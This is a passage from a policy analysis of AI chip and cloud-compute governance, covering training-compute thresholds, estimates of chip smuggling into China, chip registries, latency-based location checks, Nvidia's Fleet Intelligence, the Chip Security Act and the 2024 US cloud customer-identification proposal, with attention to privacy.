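Gaming cards bring in less money than data-centre chips, but they don't necessarily sell in smaller numbers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and its other products brought in about $13 billion. At an assumed average price of $500, that would be about 25 million chips in one year. Nvidia's 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips took about three years to sell and went mostly to companies. Adding gaming cards to a registry would make it several times larger. The number of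 people in it would grow by an even larger factor, because players usually own one card each.

Some people do use such machines for AI. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of hardware named in research papers, reports that citations of Apple chips rose from 741 in 2025 to 998 in 2026, ahead of AMD. It suggests that researchers are probably running and testing models on their own Macs, not training frontier models on them.

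The line between AI chips and other chips also moves. US export controls define the chips they cover by performance, and designers have begun to build circuits for AI calculations into CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. CSET found that relatively few CPUs met the control thresholds, and that most of these were recent. But Alibaba's cloud business already advertises Intel's server CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and Naver, a South Korean cloud provider, has begun to use them in place of Nvidia's chips for some applications. If regulators keep the definition fixed while ordinary processors improve, a rule on AI chips will slowly come to cover ordinary computers. They can avoid this by raising the performance limit or by covering only large clusters of chips.

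### What it costs to reach a threshold

A threshold based on training compute doesn't require a definition of an AI chip, because it applies to the total amount of computation rather than the hardware. Whether it affects individuals depends on how much that computation costs.

An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak does about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues took their figure of $5.60 an hour from Amazon's price for a three-year reservation.

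Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but the sum is easy to redo. Each dollar on the hourly price adds about $94 million to the cost of 10^26 FLOP:

| Price of one H100 for an hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $5.60 | $52 million | $524 million |
| $3.00 | $28 million | $281 million |
| $2.00 | $19 million | $187 million |
| $1.00 | $9 million | $94 million |

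The $100 million that Sastry and colleagues mention would buy 10^26 FLOP only if the rental price of an H100 fell to about $1.07 an hour. Buying the chips instead would cost almost $1 billion, because a developer would need about 39,000 H100s at $25,000 each to finish in 100 days. Servers, buildings and electricity would add to that.

At these prices, no individual will cross either threshold by accident, but the largest developers can now cross them very quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A training run of 10^26 FLOP using all of OpenAI's chips would have taken about 38 days at the end of 2023 and a little over two days at the end of 2025.

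### How many models are above the thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each. They assume that the world's AI computing power grows about fourfold a year, and that 40 per cent of it goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30 per cent afterwards. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions gives a median and a 90 per cent range:

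| Total models by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Counts from the time of the forecast allow a limited check. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the calculation gave 23. By April 2025 there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. If developers had kept up that pace, 2025 would have ended with about 55 models, more than the median but inside the range. But two months of releases are weak evidence, and they test only the first row of the table. Checking the figures for 2026 and later requires a count made on the same basis, which becomes harder as developers publish less about how they train their models.

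The number of models a law covers will also differ from the number above its threshold. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model released only in China, and that image and video generators might not count as general-purpose models. But the rules could also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. That could make the rules much less narrow, because far more companies can afford to modify a large model than to train one.

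There are fewer developers than models, since one company may release several. The share of training compute that goes to the year's largest model gives a rough idea of how many developers could work at the frontier. If that model takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5 per cent, up to twenty can. In Kumar and Manning's data the share was 46 per cent in 2020, 15 per cent in 2022 and about 10 per cent in 2024, so the frontier has probably become less exclusive. The top of the projected range for 2028 is 306 models above the EU threshold. If each came from a different developer, the threshold would reach 306 original developers, which might overwhelm a small regulator but would still be narrow by the standards of most laws.

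A fixed threshold becomes less narrow as hardware improves. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that the average AI chip will become 1.65 times as powerful each year. If the price of renting a chip stayed at $5.60 an hour, ten years of such growth would reduce the cost of 10^26 FLOP to about $3.5 million and the cost of 10^25 to about $350,000. Many university laboratories and some individuals could afford the lower figure. A threshold that now exempts small users would therefore eventually cover some of them unless it was raised.

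A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change from 2025 to 2028. Such a rule would stay narrow without revision, but it would suit only a regulator who worries more about the leading models than about any fixed level of ability.

### Few owners can still hold a lot of data

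Few firms control AI chips, but they use them for many purposes. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 30 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts people see, and Google also uses them in its search engine. A rule on all large clusters would therefore cover a lot of work that has nothing to do with dangerous models, much of which uses information about ordinary people.

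Frontier developers also hold such information. OpenAI serves around one billion users, and about half of its computing in 2025 went to running its products. That works out to more than 1,000 users for each H100's worth of computing. An inspector could count the chips without learning anything about the users, but with permission to read the data being processed, the inspector could see what users had typed.

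## Enforcement records: resale, diversion and location checks

A chip maker knows who first buys its chips. That buyer can sell them to a dealer, who can split the batch among several customers, and any of those customers can sell again. Records used to enforce a rule that depends on who holds a chip therefore have to include every resale, or they will go out of date.

US export controls provide the best evidence about what happens to chips after their first sale. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and investigators, journalists and researchers have since tried to estimate how many arrived anyway. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it.

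### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist estimated this number by simulation. They picked the two kinds of large-scale smuggling they thought most likely and gave each unknown quantity, such as the size of an order, a range of plausible values, based on public reporting where they could. A computer then drew values from those ranges many times and added up the chips each time. The median total was roughly 140,000. They warn readers not to treat the result as a sum of confirmed cases.

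Their supporting evidence is suggestive but rough. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They write elsewhere that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000, and the range is the safer guide. Their median for 2024 is also eleven times as high as in October 2023, when they gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips that year.

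Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for the total up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, deducts some for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scales up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

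It is mildly reassuring that the two are so close. Epoch AI's figures also resemble the CNAS estimate, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from Grunewald and Fist.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent detection rate would imply a million smuggled chips in total, and an 80 per cent rate would imply 125,000. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

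Chips are no longer easy to count after they have been resold several times. The best public estimate of the number smuggled into China is a range whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

### Charges and convictions

Court records are more specific than estimates, but they contain mostly accusations. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged a group of people with smuggling advanced chips to China through other countries, according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site summarising a congressional committee's press release. In March 2026 the department charged three more people in a far larger case, involving servers worth billions of dollars. Epoch AI says the accused include employees of Supermicro, an American server maker.

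In the March indictment, prosecutors say that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specifically say that about $510 million of these went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, as Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) explains. Epoch AI thinks other passages of the indictment imply that at least half of all the chips reached China. An indictment sets out what prosecutors hope to prove and is not a finding of guilt.

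Much less diversion has been admitted or proven than alleged. Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged cases, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It cites a plea deal in only one, involving the company Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, about 0.6 per cent of the total in H100 equivalents.

Nearly 90 per cent of the total comes from two cases, the Supermicro indictment and the alleged diversion of chips by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Megaspeed case rests on Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says that his company counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility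 that Megaspeed diverted nothing. If both cases proved unfounded, the known total would fall to about 30,000 H100 equivalents.

Prosecutions also can't show how much diversion goes undetected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. With so few officers, BIS will probably concentrate on the biggest cases, so the record contains little about people who sell chips a few dozen at a time. Exporters have little reason to fill the gap, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Grunewald and Fist argue that this encourages exporters to do only minimal checks.

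For the same reason, the number of indictments is a poor measure of the trend in smuggling. A year with many indictments might reflect more smuggling, more investigators or one good informant. Cases also take time to become public, so some chips diverted in 2025 may not appear in any court record until 2027 or later.

The US Senate has passed a bill that might expose more cases by paying whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. These rewards protect privacy better than a general register would, because the government learns only about chip owners whom somebody already suspects. However, some of the people informants name will be innocent.

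### Resale and chip registries

The small number of companies that design and make AI chips does nothing to limit how many people can own one later.

Suppose a cloud company buys a server with eight AI chips, and a registry records the purchase as one entry. Four years later the company replaces the server and sells the old one to a second-hand dealer, who takes it apart and sells each chip to a different buyer. There have now been ten transactions, and the registry has to list the cloud company, the dealer and eight small buyers. Some server chips are awkward to sell separately, but Grunewald and Fist found sellers offering individual cards as well as whole servers.

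The largest case in Epoch AI's list involves about 80,000 chips, but the list also includes a merchant in Shenzhen who had 60 and a college student who had six. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in China, many of whom had only dozens of chips to sell. If a registry lists a sole trader or a student under their own name, the entry is personal data.

Manufacturers' records can't replace such a registry because they identify the original customer but don't track the hardware after that. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg reported finding advanced Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia.

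A registry might not catch the dealers who matter most either. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so dealers there have no reason to report to a US agency. The registry would probably have good information about law-abiding small owners in friendly countries and little about the market it was designed to expose.

The number of people recorded would depend on who has to report. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would eventually include small owners. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and making approved shipping companies report to BIS. This would mostly record businesses, but it would lose track of a chip once the last approved shipper delivered it.

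One way to keep private persons out of a chip registry is to cover only chips designed for AI data centres. This exempts gaming cards, and therefore most private owners. It works less well as data-centre chips age, because a ten-year-old H100 will still be covered when a hobbyist buys it cheaply.

A registry that exempted anyone with eight chips or fewer would leave out nearly all private individuals, and a limit of 100 would also leave out many university laboratories. Judging by known cases, these exemptions would miss few diverted chips. Of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list, fewer than 500 come from cases involving under 1,000 chips. That probably understates how many would be missed, since small sales are less likely to attract attention and a large scheme can consist of many small transactions. Regulators would at least have to add together the holdings of related companies.

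The two exemptions work best together. A registry of data-centre chips held in lots of more than 100 would include the large owners and most commercial dealers, but almost no private individuals. Dealers could keep their own invoices for sales below the limit, and an investigator with grounds for suspicion could ask for them.

### How a location check works

Instead of following every sale, a government could periodically check where the chips are. The leading method uses the time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works, and the process has five steps:

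1. Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. Recent Nvidia chips already have one.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. It should include a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, which proves which chip has answered.
4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.
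5. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step is a short sum. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, or a hundredth of a second, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres. It had to go out and come back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres:

distance ≤ (200,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

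A very cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and get 1,500 kilometres.

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and every machine along the way adds a delay. These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so the check can prove that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away. A chip that responds slowly might be in another country or in the right building with a bad connection.

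Landmarks have to be close to the chip to be useful. Singapore is more than 1,500 kilometres from mainland China, so a chip that answers a landmark there within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland, even on the cautious calculation. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. Some honest owners may be unable to meet that limit.

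A check of this kind reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is. If the check places the chip within a circle of radius 1,000 kilometres, the chip could be anywhere in an area of about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the size of India. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or whose data it is processing. If checks are frequent, their log also shows when the chip was connected. That would be mildly sensitive for an individual who owned a chip, but for a cloud company with thousands of chips, the log contains no personal data unless someone connects it to customer records.

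Location checks could also help estimate undetected diversion. If every exported chip had to respond to regular checks, the number that stopped responding would give a rough upper limit on how many had gone missing. Some of those chips would be broken or in storage, and the count would exclude chips sold before the checks began. It would still be better evidence than enforcement records, which cover only the people who were caught.

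### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia has built a location check into software called Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more than location. Data-centre operators install a program on their servers that sends readings to an online dashboard. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the readings cover power draw, including short spikes, and how heavily each chip is used. The software also tracks heat, memory traffic, the links between chips and the software versions on each server.

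A location check goes no further than the second level of information set out earlier (where chips are). Utilisation data is at the fourth level (how much chips are used), and the pattern of power draw may give clues to the fifth (what type of work they run). None of this data includes the content of the work, but a month of utilisation and power readings could reveal commercial secrets, such as when a laboratory started a large training run.

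It is unclear how much of this Nvidia sees. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program whose code anyone can inspect, and which only reads data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when its chips turn up where they aren't allowed, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. If only customers can read the dashboard, it is an inventory of their own equipment, but if Nvidia can read it too, one company will hold a detailed record of how its customers, some of whom compete with each other, use their machines.

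The software has been voluntary for most customers, and Jacobs thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would also require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

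*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that more than 100,000 data-centre chips already use the software. That is less than 1.5 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The figure also doesn't show how well the software detects diversion, because the companies that agreed to install it early may be the least likely to divert chips. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the location checks would work in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia did not disclose any penalty for refusing.

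The requirement is narrow, since it applies to a group of specialised companies and to no private individuals. Its effect on privacy is harder to justify, because Nvidia's statement mentions only identity and location, and a program that reported only those would seem to be enough.

The requirement also doesn't remove the need for a registry of which chips each customer should have. If a diverted chip's new owner never installs the program, the chip will send no readings, and nobody will notice unless they were expecting some.

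### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make checks of this kind a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December, House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on that version.

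The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. Eastland's sources say the final negotiations changed very little, though some wording may differ.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a location signal, periodic inspections, or regular declarations by a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Inspections would reveal much more than declarations, since an inspector walks through the building and a declaration might contain only one number.

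The department could also record the location and current end-user of every covered chip. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, exporting or guarding the chips. This would be close to a full registry of exported AI chips. The record is optional, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants it to be compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also wants inspections to be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are.

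Several clauses limit whom the Act affects. The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require security mechanisms for products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", so gaming cards and home computers would not be covered. Chips inside the United States are also exempt, but a student in Kuala Lumpur who bought an imported second-hand H100 might be covered. The amendment contains no exemption for small quantities.

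These limits are weaker than they look, because a law that doesn't direct an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it, and the amendment expressly preserves the department's other powers under export law. The same wording applies to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and to geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Act would not require the department to demand either, but that doesn't settle whether existing law would allow it to.

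The amendment directs the department to consult privacy experts and to be flexible in countries with their own data-protection laws. If the department later develops stricter mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. The amendment's operative provisions don't limit how long officials may keep the record of chips and end-users. Setting a minimum quantity for inclusion and a deletion date would fix most of the record's problems for private owners.

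### Objections to tracking chips

For a long time the chip industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the story from MIT Technology Review. Seventeen days after that report, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in principle, although nobody has yet shown that it works on millions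 of chips against determined smugglers.

Security is a more serious worry. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. This is a strong argument against remote control of chips, but a location check doesn't require it. The chip only has to sign a message, which it can do with its owner's full knowledge.

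Hoefer (2025) makes a wider version of the argument in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He warns that any tracking system would attract attackers and could end up broadcasting the location of sensitive sites. He also thinks people could easily reroute location signals. Rerouting is less of a problem for checks based on delay, since a longer route makes the chip look further away. But he is right about the records, which would attract thieves even if every chip were secure. Coarse locations and short retention periods would reduce the damage from a leak.

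Hoefer also argues that the burden would fall on law-abiding companies while smugglers carried on. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies servers in Malaysia, made a similar complaint to Martin about new US export rules, which add paperwork for honest customers who have already passed background checks. Yet he was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get their chips approved. The direct costs look small for the AI chip industry. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million to update the chips' built-in software, plus about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmarks, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all of them.

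False alarms might intrude on owners' privacy more than the location checks do. If a million chips were checked and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, officials would have to question owners about a thousand chips, and each inquiry would collect more information than the check itself. The June amendment should help by giving owners a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before anyone reports it.

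China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, and Nvidia denied it, according to TRT World. Other foreign customers may worry too, and some might turn to Huawei. Supporters of tracking reply that customers install the software themselves and can read its code, and that Huawei's chips are still behind in quality and quantity. The point about the code is only partly convincing, because customers can check what the program sends but can't inspect the whole chip. They also know that the program's purpose is to satisfy an American agency, so better engineering won't entirely remove their distrust.

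Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location means little by itself. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check would give the same result in both cases. He proposes looking instead at who acquires chips and how they use them, through closer vetting of customers and more monitoring of cloud computing. That might well catch more, but it would require far more information about customers than a location check.

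## Legal texts: what cloud identity rules collect about customers

Location checks and chip registries don't show who is using a rented chip, because the chip stays in one building while its users change. A government that wants to control who uses rented chips therefore has to require someone to identify the customers.

For years American export law barely touched the sale of computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that such sales fell outside its rules because the seller doesn't ship or transmit anything to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. A Chinese company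 that couldn't lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country.

### One proposal from two executive orders

The most detailed American plan for identifying cloud customers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Commerce Department proposed that January. It was meant to carry out two executive orders with quite different aims.

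President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to combat foreign hacking, not to regulate AI. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. The order directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, required reports on very large models and computing clusters. It set a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. That much computing costs about $520,000 at $5.60 an hour for an H100. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

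Another provision, which had less to do with AI, would have affected more people. It would have required American cloud providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign person who opened an account. It had no compute threshold, so it would have covered someone renting one cheap server from a reseller in Jakarta.

### Which services the proposal covered

The department defined infrastructure as a service as any product that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets customers run software they choose. The definition included free trials and applied regardless of the service's size or whether it used AI chips.

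The department also thought its definition would cover three services that most people would not describe as renting a computer:

- Content delivery networks keep copies of a website in many places, so that pages load quickly for visitors.
- Proxy services pass on a user's internet traffic, so that a website sees the proxy's address instead of the user's.
- Domain name resolution services look up the numerical address that belongs to a website's name.

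Proxies are the most worrying of these for privacy. Some people use them to keep a website or a government from knowing what they read, and having to give a name and address partly defeats that purpose. One useful limit was that the proposal's duties applied only to accounts, meaning formal business relationships with recorded transactions. A website's visitors wouldn't have had to identify themselves to its content delivery network, but its foreign owner might have.

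The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American providers and resellers, and that each would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. Multiplying the high figures gives about 1.8 million identity checks a year. The low figures give about 2,000, because the department assumed that only 20 of the 25 providers would have to do anything new. The low estimate is hard to believe, since four large companies dominate the market and probably open far more than 100 foreign accounts each. Even the low estimate is at least twenty times the number of actors that Heim guessed in 2023 were renting more than 1,000 AI chips for a couple of months.

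The breadth makes sense if the aim is to catch hackers, who may need only one cheap server, which is also why the department refused to exempt small companies. An advocate of compute governance could fairly reply that this was mostly a cybersecurity rule, so its faults aren't evidence against rules on AI chips. But the check on resellers' customers came from the AI order, so AI policy was responsible for part of the breadth.

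### How a provider finds out who is foreign

The proposal required providers to verify only foreign customers. The difficulty is that a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody.

Under the proposal, a US person could be a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A Kenyan student in Boston would count as a US person, and so would an American living in Berlin. Providers normally ask for an email address and a credit card, which don't establish whether a customer is a US person.

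If the customer was a company, the provider also had to check its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it. An American start-up would have had to give the details of a foreign investor who held a third of its shares.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was inconsistent about what data Americans would have to provide. Its explanation of the proposal described a minimum set of data that providers would collect from all prospective customers. The draft regulation required that set only from foreign customers and foreign owners, and let providers decide what they needed to establish that someone was American. Under either version, a provider would have to make reasonable efforts to check anyone who claimed to be a US person. Once it was satisfied that the customer and all the owners were US persons, its other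 duties under the rule would end for that account.

Providers would probably have found it simplest to ask everyone the same questions. The department invited comments on whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but it didn't propose requiring this.

### The data fields

The draft regulation required a provider to obtain the following from every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner before opening an account:

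1. Full legal name, or every name under which a business has traded.
2. Street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service.
3. Means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account number or cryptocurrency wallet.
4. Email address.
5. Telephone number.
6. The internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access.

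Companies also had to name their beneficial owners and the jurisdiction under whose law they were formed. The department left out national identity numbers because it considered collecting them burdensome and unnecessary. But a provider that checked someone's passport would have had to keep a copy or a description of it.

An online shop already collects most of this. The last item, the log of IP addresses, is different because it builds up over the life of the account. IP addresses often reveal a person's city or employer, so a log kept to check identity would also record behaviour, showing roughly where each customer was and when they were working.

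Providers would have had to keep all these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The department proposed no maximum. If a customer used an account for ten years, the provider would have had to keep the earliest log entries for at least twelve.

For most customers, the records would have stayed with the provider. The draft rule required the provider to protect them, for example with encryption, and to keep out employees who didn't need them. Police and other investigators would have had to request the records, and one of the rule's stated aims was to make such requests easier. Each year, the provider would have sent the Commerce Department a certification with a description of its procedures, its number of customers and a list of its foreign resellers. It would also have reported details of foreign accounts whose holders it had failed to verify,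 including when each account began and what it knew about the nature of the account.

A provider could have been exempted from the identity checks by persuading the department that it already had a good programme for preventing abuse, which meant looking for warning signs, such as unusual account activity, and responding to them. The department would also have considered whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information. Customers of an exempt provider might therefore have given less information when they signed up but had their activity monitored more closely afterwards. That would have been worse for many of them, since what a person does on a server is usually more sensitive than their name and address.

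### Reports on large training runs

The AI part of the proposal would have reached far fewer customers, but it would have sent much more about them to the government.

A provider had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. It had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. If the customer had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller reported to the provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Officials could then ask for more information, and the provider had 15 days to answer.

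Each report would have contained the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and log of IP addresses. It would also have covered the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the model of AI chip
- how the customer stored the trained weights and protected access to them
- any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code, or caused other serious damage

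Most of this information is commercially sensitive, and the security policies would interest a thief. The card number and IP log are personal data if they belong to an individual employee, and it is hard to see how either would help an official judge whether a model was dangerous. The rule was narrow, but not especially private for those it covered.

The proposal might not have stayed narrow either, because it contained no fixed compute threshold. The department would have set the technical conditions in interpretive rules, which American agencies can normally issue without public comment. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed serious security risks, as well as models with other "technical parameters of concern". If the department had lowered the threshold, the reports would have included card numbers and IP logs of much smaller customers.

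Providers also had to tell the department what tools they used to detect these training runs. This assumes providers can infer what type of work a customer is doing, which is a separate technical question. "Knowledge" of a run included awareness that one was highly probable, and the department could infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts.

### Objections to the proposal

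The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics, objected to the 2024 proposal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association for hosting companies and similar businesses, and several consumer groups also objected.

The Global Network Initiative argued, among other things, that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law generally forbids companies that offer communications or computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, unless an exception applies. With a subpoena, investigators can obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and network address, which is nearly the same data the proposal lists.

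The conflict looks most serious for the AI reports. Under the identity part, the provider would have kept the records until an investigator asked for them, and the investigator might still have needed a subpoena. Under the AI part, the provider would have sent the same kinds of data to the Commerce Department automatically, even if no one suspected the customer of anything. The department could have reduced the conflict by asking only for a company's name and the size of its training run, though even a name is a customer record.

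The department had heard related complaints in 2021, when it first asked for comments on the hacking order and received 21 responses. Some commenters worried about European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with such laws, because the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. It didn't specify which data or which exemptions.

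Other commenters thought the checks wouldn't work because sophisticated hackers could get around them. This objection also matters for privacy, because professional fraudsters can supply stolen names and cards. The records might then describe ordinary customers, who supply their real details, more accurately than the intended targets. The proposal partly allowed for this by requiring a way to help customers whose stolen information had been used to open an account.

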